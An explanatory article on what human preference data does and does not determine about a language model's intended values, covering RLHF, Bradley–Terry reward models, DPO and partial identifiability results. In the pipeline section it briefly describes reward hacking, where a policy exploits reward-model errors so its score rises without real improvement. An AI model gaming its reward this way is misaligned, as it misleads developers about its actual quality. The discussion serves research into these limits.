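# What human preference data determines about intended values, and what it leaves open

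## From human comparisons to a trained model

Developers train AI language models partly on records of human choice. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and the developer gathers many thousands of these marks into a preference dataset. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The aim is a language model that pursues its intended values, meaning what its developers want it to pursue. The recorded choices are evidence about those values but don't fully determine them, because many different reward models can fit one dataset equally well and still give different scores to answers unlike any in it.

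In an old story, researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in a forest. Their photographs show tanks only on sunny days and the empty forest only on cloudy days, and the network learns to sort them perfectly by brightness. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats this as a problem of several concepts fitting one set of labels. A person looking through the pictures might notice that the labeller could have meant tanks, sunshine or brightness, and would ask which. The labels are not enough to tell, because all three concepts sort the photographs the same way.

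| Photograph | In the training set? | Answer under the rule "tank" | Answer under the rule "sunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty forest, cloudy day | Yes | No | No |
| Tank, cloudy day | No | Yes | No |
| Empty forest, sunny day | No | No | Yes |

The two rules agree on every kind of photograph in the training set and disagree on every kind missing from it. A million more pictures of the kinds already included would not help decide between them. Testing on pictures held back from training would not help either, if those came from the same two days. A single labelled photograph of a tank under cloud would decide between the rules, but somebody has to think of taking it. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical learner that already classifies by brightness and asks a person about random patterns of middling brightness. The person sees no tanks and keeps answering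 no, so the learner adopts a stricter standard for sunshine but gets no better at identifying tanks.

The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings, in which the giveaway is variously the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. It traces them to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Its author would prefer that people use real cases of biased data. The logic of the table still holds, and it also applies to preferences. Suppose that in every pair of a preference dataset the annotators chose the more accurate answer, and that this answer was also the longer one. "Accurate is better" and "longer is better" then fit the dataset equally well, but they predict different choices between a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

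### The pipeline

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022 as the standard one. The recipe starts with a base model, which can only continue a text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large base model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar. Training on roughly ten thousand example questions with good answers turns the base model into one that replies to what people ask. All the later steps build on that model.

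The developer next has the model write two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks one, following long written instructions. Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. People can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. A chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Anthropic's early annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained only on which answer they preferred. The answers also tend to come from a recent version of the model being trained, because such data works best, according to Lambert. A preference dataset is therefore concentrated around the answers that one family of models wrote at one time.

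Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices relate to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives the form that reward modelling uses:

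P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. For example, scores of 105 and 104 give the same probability as scores of 5 and 4.

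The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

When the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. When it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the chosen answer's score up past the other. If 73 annotators in 100 chose A over B, the loss on that pair is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher. But most real pairs are judged only once, and one judgement can't distinguish a 73% preference from a 99% one. The reward model sets the gaps between scores by pooling judgements across pairs that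 it represents as similar, and two models that represent the pairs differently can pool them differently.

In the last step the developer trains the policy, the model that produces the answers. It starts as a copy of the model that replies to questions, and a frozen copy of that same model stays in place as the reference policy. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training maximises has two parts:

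average score − β × divergence from the reference policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. An answer that the policy has made ten times likelier contributes a value of 2.3 to that average, so with β at 0.1 it needs about 0.23 points of extra score to offset the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would raise the score.

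Developers include the penalty because the reward model approximates human judgement and makes errors. Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards answers that exploit those errors, so its score rises but its answers don't improve. Researchers call this reward hacking. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it contains no information about which of the reward model's scores are wrong.

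Some developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference policy's. The policy then contains its own implicit scores. Because these scores are based on the same pairs, the same cases remain open, and developers no longer have a separate reward model in which to look for the ambiguity.

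### What human comparisons are used for in 2026

Human comparisons were central to the 2022 recipe but are now one source of training signal among several. The largest growth has been in tasks that a program can check, where the model is rewarded for solving a mathematics problem correctly or writing code that passes its tests. DeepSeek used such problems for the main reinforcement learning of its 2025 reasoning model, R1. It added reward models fitted to preferences in a final stage, which combined both kinds of reward to refine the model for general use.

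Many of the qualities people want in a language model's answers can't be checked against an answer key. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert gives as examples which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking fails, pairwise preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer to one prompt. If the prompt asks for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria might include "exactly five artefacts", which anyone can verify, and language that stimulates curiosity, which somebody still has to judge. The two forms are not fully separate, since *JudgmentBench* cites work that uses rubrics to generate artificial preference data and other work that uses preference data to train a rubric generator.

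Language models now also do much of the comparing. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model reads two answers together with a principle from a written list and picks the answer that better satisfies it. The result is still a preference dataset, so everything about fitting a reward model to pairs still applies. Much of the appeal is that model judgements are cheaper. Lambert puts a human judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's judgement at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while artificial data has low noise and high bias. This difference affects whether gaps in a dataset can be detected from the data itself. When annotators contradict one another, their disagreement is at least some evidence of uncertainty, whereas a model with a consistent bias produces a million consistent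 labels that all share it.

Companies now also publish descriptions of what they intend, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the goal of training after the initial text-prediction stage as behaviour that fits the constitution. It also says that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic therefore still uses human choices alongside written values, even though it did most to popularise AI feedback. How much weight each carries in the newest models is not public. Lambert adds that outsiders can hardly check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because the steps from specification to data to behaviour are largely unaudited.

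### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians had met the underlying problem long before anyone trained a language model. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) observed that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same, lowest error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest case is choosing the five variables out of thirty that give the best prediction. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many have errors within 1% of the lowest. He prints three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with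 about equal test error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that Breiman did not claim to be the first to notice the effect. But his term is still used, and later researchers formally defined the collection of near-best models as the Rashomon set.

Breiman worried mostly about explanation. If three equations predict equally well but each makes different variables important, a scientist who happens to fit one of them will draw conclusions that the data does not support. With reward models, the predictions are the greater worry. Two models with the same average error on test pairs can still rank particular pairs in opposite ways, and equal test error guarantees nothing about pairs unlike those in the test set. Policy training favors outputs that score highly, even when they are unlike those in the test set.

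### Choices, values and behaviour

People who ask whether a model has "learned human preferences" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A question about what annotators value may be a question about their choices. Given the comparisons on record, which answer would the same annotators pick in a pair they haven't seen? For example, the dataset where accurate answers were always long doesn't show whether they would pick a short correct answer over a long wrong one. Choices are observable, so a developer who thinks of the right pair can ask them.

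Or the developer may be asking what the choices reveal about intended values. Suppose most annotators pick the long wrong answer. They may value thoroughness, or they may have had only a minute and a half and been unable to check the facts, in which case the choice is a mistake by their own standards. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things, and lists reasons to expect them to diverge in annotation work: preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and reduce many considerations to one number. Collecting more choices from the same annotators under the same conditions does not distinguish between these explanations.

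The third thing is how the trained model behaves where the dataset has no relevant comparisons. A reward model scores every answer it is given, including the short correct answer and the long wrong one. If no recorded pair bears on which is better, their scores depend on the network's design, its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Policy training uses these scores exactly as it uses scores supported by thousands of comparisons. Retraining the reward model from different starting weights may reverse the ranking, so some researchers study whether such disagreements can warn a developer before a policy has learned to write long wrong answers.

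## What unlimited comparisons would determine

Small datasets and careless annotators account for some of the disagreement between reward models, and a developer can spend money on both problems. To see what would be left, suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the developer can collect as many judgements of each recorded pair as it likes. The share of annotators who choose A over B then settles at the true probability P, and the developer can run the formula backwards to get the gap between the scores:

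r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise data can identify only such differences. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it to one value, and partially identified if the data would narrow it only to a set of values. The reward difference within a recorded pair is identified, but the reward function as a whole is only partially identified. Whether that matters depends on which other reward functions are in the set.

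### One free constant per prompt

A reward function r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x. Adding a number C(x) that depends only on the prompt might raise the score of every answer to one tax question by 100 points and lower the score of every answer to a request for a poem by 40. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores and doesn't change which preferences the function predicts, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025).

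C(x) makes no difference to policy training either. Under the KL penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding C(x) multiplies this weight by exp(C(x) / β) for every answer to the prompt. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the common factor cancels and the policy stays the same.

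Other uses of the scores depend on C(x). For example, a developer might sort prompts by the score of the model's answer to find the prompts the model handles worst. A suitable C(x) could put that list in any order.

### Groups of rewards that no data can separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this reasoning into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can tell R₁ from R₂, and the two belong to the same group. An application is another function g, such as the one that takes a reward function and returns the best policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

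f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

so that every reward in a group gives the same result. Comparisons within prompts put all the rewards that differ by some C(x) into one group. Policy training tolerates that grouping, and sorting prompts by score does not. The ambiguity also carries over to anything computed from the data, so a cleverer way of fitting the reward model can't remove it.

Their theorems concern an agent that acts over many steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a full sequence of these steps. Its return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ, a number below 1, once for every earlier step. A language model fits this description if the prompt is the starting state and either the whole answer is a single action or each word is a separate action.

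One way to change R without changing any comparison is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the state "plan written" and 0 everywhere else. The agent gains 9 extra points when it enters that state and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the loss to 9, which cancels the gain. The total is also zero if the agent stays longer, because it loses 1 point, before discounting, for each extra step. An annotator who judges trajectories by their returns therefore can't detect these extra points. Researchers have also known since 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

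Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine R up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state. The other is any change to the reward of a transition that the agent cannot reach from any starting state. Φ must have the same value at every starting state because their annotators may compare trajectories with different starts. If annotators compare only trajectories with the same starting state, Φ can take a different value at each one, which restores the free constant C(x).

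The result depends on what annotators compare and on whether they make mistakes:

| What annotators compare | How they choose | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry noise | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starts; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Fragments of any length | Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories | No mistakes | Everything in the first row, the scale of R, and in some environments more |
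| Fragments of any length | No mistakes | Rewards of impossible steps, the scale of R, and in some environments any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and keeps zero at zero |
| Gambles over whole trajectories | No mistakes | Everything in the first row and the scale of R |

Noisy comparisons of fragments leave so little open because the theorem lets annotators compare a single step with an empty fragment. The empty fragment's return is zero, so the difference in return between the two is the step's reward. Developers of language models don't collect comparisons with empty fragments, so the first row is the closer analogy to their data.

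In a fixed environment, nothing in the first row changes which policy is best, so annotators of this ideal kind would give a developer all it needed to compute that policy. But "unlimited data" in these theorems means that annotators judge every pair of possible trajectories many times.

### Why mistakes are informative

Annotators who sometimes choose the worse option tell a developer more than annotators who never do. Suppose an agent can end up with outcome A, B or C, worth 3, 1 and 0. A safe route always leads to B, and a risky route leads to A or C with equal chance. The risky route is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If B were worth 2, the agent should take the safe route. Annotators who never make mistakes rank A above B above C in both cases. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer B to C 73% of the time if B is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth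 2, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the gap in value is.

The size of gaps can matter even when nothing is left to chance, because a model can't be ideal on every prompt and has to trade prompts off against one another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a model that can't tell three questions apart and so has to answer all of them with one strategy. These numbers fit their example:

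| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, although it isn't the best on any single question. With error-free comparisons, standard RLHF in effect counts pairwise wins, so it chooses A. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons alone, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that typical values lead to such a large shortfall. They suggest that backtracking, where a model goes back to check its own reasoning, is a real example of a strategy like C, because it helps across many problems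 but looks clumsy on each easy one. When they used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of an annotator, it usually chose a correct answer without backtracking over a correct answer with it.

Annotators' mistakes help only if the developer knows how the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap in value between outcomes. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the risky route leads to A 40% of the time, which makes it worth 1.2. Annotators prefer B to C 73% of the time, A to B 88% and A to C 95%. Under the logistic curve, B is worth 1, so the risky route is better. But a different curve could fit the same percentages, giving 73% at a gap of 1.3, 88% at a gap of 1.7 and 95% at a gap of 3. B would then be worth 1.3, and the safe route would be better. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves more generally that the best policy can be impossible to determine even when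 only two curves are possible.

They also prove that if the curve is known and steep enough everywhere, an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from comparisons with no more experience of its environment than it would need if it saw the rewards directly. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, rising only from 99.3% at a gap of 5 to 99.8% at a gap of 6, so measuring large gaps takes a very large number of judgements. *Preference Identification* (2018) adds that even a large finite dataset can poorly approximate a preference that infinite data would reveal perfectly.

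Even the Bradley–Terry formula leaves open how an answer's strength relates to its value. Reward modelling takes the value to be the logarithm of the strength, while Zhao and colleagues consider the case where it is the strength itself. A 73% preference for A over B then means that A is 2.7 times as good, which fits values of 2.7 and 1 as well as 0.27 and 0.1. The values for each prompt can be multiplied separately by any positive number without changing the predicted preferences. The data therefore can't determine whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another, and training can again go badly wrong.

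Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to inferring how much an improvement matters from how often annotators choose it. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same gap in score because annotators choose them equally often. The objection is to the assumption that annotators follow the model, not to the theorems, since annotators who followed it exactly would care equally about both improvements.

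With no assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option people value more. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain how a person can usually choose the option they value less. Suppose that x feels better than y by 1 point on 60% of occasions and worse by 4 points on the rest. The person picks x 60% of the time, although on average x is worth 1 point less. Each further assumption about the noise buys a further conclusion:

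- If the noise is symmetric, the option that people choose more often is the one they value more.
- If it also has the same distribution in every pair, comparisons of x and y with a third option z reveal which of x and y is better, even if nobody has compared them directly.
- If the exact distribution is known, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the same comparisons give the probability of choosing x over y.

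Choices alone can't confirm these assumptions, because nobody observes the momentary values behind the choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace some of the assumptions, since people tend to decide faster when the difference in value between the options feels larger.

### Using a reward in another environment

The result about best policies holds for the environment in which the reward was learned. Skalse and colleagues also consider environments where the same actions lead to different outcomes, or to the same outcomes with different probabilities. Their Theorem 4.2 covers data sources that depend on a reward function only through its average over each action's possible outcomes. For any reward function R₁, any two environments, and any target value L(s, a) for each action a in each state s, there is a reward function R₂ with the same averages as R₁ in the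 first environment. In the second, R₂'s average equals L(s, a) wherever that action's outcome probabilities differ between the two.

The proof amounts to solving two equations in two unknowns. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance during training, both outcomes are truly worth 1, and after deployment X occurs 60% of the time. A learned reward could assign −504 to X and 506 to Y. Its average in training is 1, which matches the true value, but its average in deployment is 0.6 × (−504) + 0.4 × 506 = −100. Other pairs of numbers that also average 1 in training could make the deployment average +100 or any other value.

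Demonstrations are a data source of this kind, because an expert's choice of action depends on the averages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a stronger version of the result for demonstrations. However slightly the second environment differs from the first, rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can be as far apart in the second as the paper's distance measure allows. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If R depends only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

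Theorem 4.2 does not apply to comparisons of trajectories, because annotators see which outcome occurred. Their comparisons would soon show that a trajectory with Y is not 1,010 points better than the same trajectory with X. But trajectory comparisons have two other weaknesses. The first is that potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. In the "plan written" example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would gain 9 points on entering the state and lose only 8 on leaving it, so it would gain from every visit. The second, larger weakness is that steps unreachable in the first environment may be reachable in the second, and the data does not limit their rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states differ greatly, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over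 others that fit equally well.

### Answers that nobody compared

A preference dataset for a language model has gaps of this kind because annotators see only a tiny part of what a policy could write. Suppose that for one prompt they compare answer A with B, and C with D. Unlimited judgements determine the difference in score within each pair. They don't show whether A is better than C, because adding 50 points to both C and D changes no prediction about either pair. Unlike the harmless constant, which is added to all the answers to a prompt, this one is added to only some of them, so it changes which answer the policy learns to give.

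Comparing B with C would join the two pairs, and the gap between A and C would then be the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed list of items, which is that comparisons determine every score up to one shared constant if chains of wins lead from each item to every other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer in a compared pair wins some of the time, so with unlimited judgements it is enough for chains of compared pairs to connect all the answers.

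Preference datasets rarely come close to unlimited comparisons, since nearly every answer in them is unique. When each prompt has only one pair of answers, the dataset consists of thousands of unconnected pairs. If a reward model could score each text independently of all others, perfect knowledge of those pairs would reveal nothing about an answer outside them. Developers connect the pairs by assuming that scores depend on features many answers share, such as accuracy or tone.

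### Accuracy and length

Shared features only help if they vary separately. The accurate answers that were always longer provide the simplest case. Let the reward be

r = a × accuracy + b × length

where the developer can measure both features and wants to learn the weights a and b. In every recorded pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and annotators choose it 73% of the time. The gap between its score and the other answer's is a × 1 + b × 1, and a share of 73% means a gap of 1. The whole dataset, however large it grows, therefore gives a single equation:

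a + b = 1

If a policy writes an answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than another, the gap between the two is a − b, which the equation does not determine.

| Weights (a, b) | Chance of choosing the longer, more accurate answer in a recorded pair | Chance of choosing a shorter, more accurate answer over a longer, less accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only accuracy counts | 73% | 73% |
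| (0, 1): only length counts | 73% | 27% |
| (2, −1): accuracy counts double and length counts against | 73% | 95% |

All three models have the same average loss on the data, 0.58 per judgement, and no model can achieve a lower loss. The short accurate answer and the long inaccurate one therefore form an open comparison, a pair that equally good models rank in opposite orders.

Since a can be any number, the chance in the last column can take any value between 0 and 100%. If a developer also assumes that neither accuracy nor length ever counts against an answer, a must be from 0 to 1 and the chance from 27% to 73%, which still doesn't determine which of the two answers ranks higher. The dataset does determine the chances for some comparisons it doesn't contain. For example, all three models predict an 88% chance that an answer will be preferred to one that is two units less accurate and two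 units shorter.

Liu, Shi and Sun give the general form, in which a list of features φ(x, y) replaces accuracy and length, and a list η replaces the two weights. Fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, so the data determines η only up to changes that leave every recorded reward gap the same. In the example, every recorded difference is (1, 1), so moving the weights along (1, −1), as from (0, 1) to (1, 0) or (2, −1), changes no recorded gap. The data determines the result of a new comparison if its feature difference is a linear combination of recorded differences. Otherwise, its gap can take any value.

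The same point limits statistical guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the dataset grows, with error measured by a matrix built from the recorded feature differences. For accuracy and length, this measure is the absolute error in a + b. It shrinks to zero as more pairs arrive, while the error in a − b can stay arbitrarily large. Their guarantee of a good policy requires a separate assumption that the data covers the relevant directions well enough.

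If annotators also compared equally accurate answers of different lengths, their choices would determine b, and therefore a. With unlimited data, pairs whose accuracy and length differences are only slightly unequal, such as (1, 0.9), would also be enough, because they would give a second equation, for a + 0.9b. But the two equations are nearly the same, so with finite data an error of 0.05 in the second becomes an error of 0.5 in b.

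Real reward models are harder to inspect. Their features are the internal numbers of a language model, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama and 12,288 in GPT-3. These numbers don't come with labels such as "length", and training the reward model usually changes the features as well as the weights, so a developer can't simply read off which directions the data has left out.

### The overlap condition

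Causal inference calls the missing condition overlap, or positivity. To learn what a drug does to older patients, for example, a trial has to give the drug to some older patients and withhold it from others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this condition to preferences by treating the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. If every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing in the dataset, and if annotators are assigned to combinations independently of how they would judge them, then the data determines the choice probability for every combination.

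No dataset of texts can satisfy that, so they offer a weaker condition, which they call latent positivity. If texts affect the reward only through certain underlying features, it is enough that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. They reserve "overlap" for the version that must hold separately within each group of annotators. The dataset of long accurate answers violates latent positivity, because a short accurate answer never appears beside a long inaccurate one. They write that nobody can disentangle the effects of perfectly correlated features, and they expect strong correlations to be common. For instance, complete answers are rarely brief, and answers on professional topics tend to be formal.

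The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the example shows. Pairs that differ only in length would determine the weights even if no pair compared a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, because the formula assumes that a unit of length is worth the same in every answer. That assumption may be false. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal length differs between a summary and a story, so comparisons of summaries can't show how long a story should be. A developer who assumes less about the form of the reward needs comparisons that cover more combinations.

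They tested how much partial correlation matters with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers on truthfulness and on how well they follow instructions. They constructed a reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, used it to label pairs of answers, and selected training sets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. They then tested the reward model trained on each set on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

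| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than 2 points, while accuracy on the reversed pairs fell by almost 7. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would hardly have noticed the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. The gap was already almost 5 points with no correlation, so correlation explains only part of it. Because the two ratings were never perfectly correlated, unlimited data would in principle have separated them.

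In a second experiment, the type of prompt and the standard for judging answers were closer to perfectly correlated. In Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another, written to provoke bad behaviour, for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels that judge both sets by both standards. They trained reward models that took the standard as an input, then tested each standard on the other set of prompts. When the training data paired each standard only with its own prompts, all three of their network designs scored just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding some prompts judged by the other standard raised the accuracy of every design. A design that discouraged the network from encoding the type of prompt raised accuracy further, but only when the training data included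 some of these cases.

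## From recorded choices to intended values

Inferring intended values from recorded choices takes assumptions about how annotators choose, what they can see, how to combine the choices of annotators who disagree, and whether they had a preference in the first place. A developer would need these assumptions even if annotators had compared every pair of answers many times and a model could predict exactly what share of them would choose each answer in any pair.

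### How people choose

Imagine annotators who always choose the longer of two answers, whichever is more accurate. At least four explanations predict exactly these choices:

| How the annotators choose | What they value |
|---|---|
| They choose the answer they value more | Length |
| They can't check accuracy, so they take length as a sign of it | Accuracy |
| They choose the answer they value less | Brevity |
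| They choose the longer answer whatever they value | Anything at all |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't rule out any set of values. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour. Every reward function has a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore R and produce the observed behaviour, as in the last row of the table. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

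That theorem is almost trivial, and scientists face a similar problem with any body of data. They usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The paper's main argument is that simplicity fails here. It measures the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

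- a planner that ignores values, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty of 1 for whatever the person in fact does

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a program for the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has an alternative that is about as simple. If someone pursues values R with planner p, then the values −R produce identical behaviour when combined with a planner that uses p to pursue the opposite of whatever values it is given.

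"About as simple" allows for a fixed amount of extra code. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a reversal that added ten bits would make the reversed values about a thousand times less likely. The argument therefore depends more on the absurd pairs, and on the claim that any sensible account of a person is much longer than those pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this because a sensible account has to include a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price somebody will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person can change their mind after hearing an argument. The results also require a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible account could be a single symbol.

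It is implausible that annotators choose what they value least, but only an assumption about people rules this out. We need the same kind of assumption to decide between the first two rows of the table, where the answer is much less obvious. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, compares this problem to choosing between two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory. But a developer who trains a policy to pursue length gets a different policy from one who trains it to pursue accuracy, even if both started from the same perfect predictions of what annotators choose.

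Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own argument by noting that people routinely tell each other's mistakes from each other's values, and often agree on which is which. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into the learning method. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, that choices vary randomly around what people value. This assumption handles random slips well, but it makes the model treat a systematic mistake as a value. For the annotators in the table, the model selects the first row.

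Reward modelling also assumes something about what annotators judge. When they compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes the wall with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so its total reward is higher, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of decisions, which they measure by regret:

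regret of a step = best expected return before the action − best expected return after choosing it

The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and it is zero if every action was the best available.

The same labels can imply different rewards under the two assumptions. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so annotators who judge decisions prefer it to the safe one even in clips where it loses. A developer who thinks they are judging outcomes would conclude that losing 10 is better than earning 0. This mistake does no harm in the original task, where the risky action is the right choice under either assumption. But if an action that always loses 10 later becomes available, the policy will choose it over the safe one.

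To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game in which they knew the dollar value of every outcome, and collected 1,812 comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison. The outcome model achieved 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so regret described the choices better, though far from perfectly. With at least about 180 comparisons, reward functions learned under either assumption led to nearly optimal play. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The wrong assumption therefore did little harm in this game, but partly because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the outcome model. Without those comparisons, the outcome model led to worse play than random moves.

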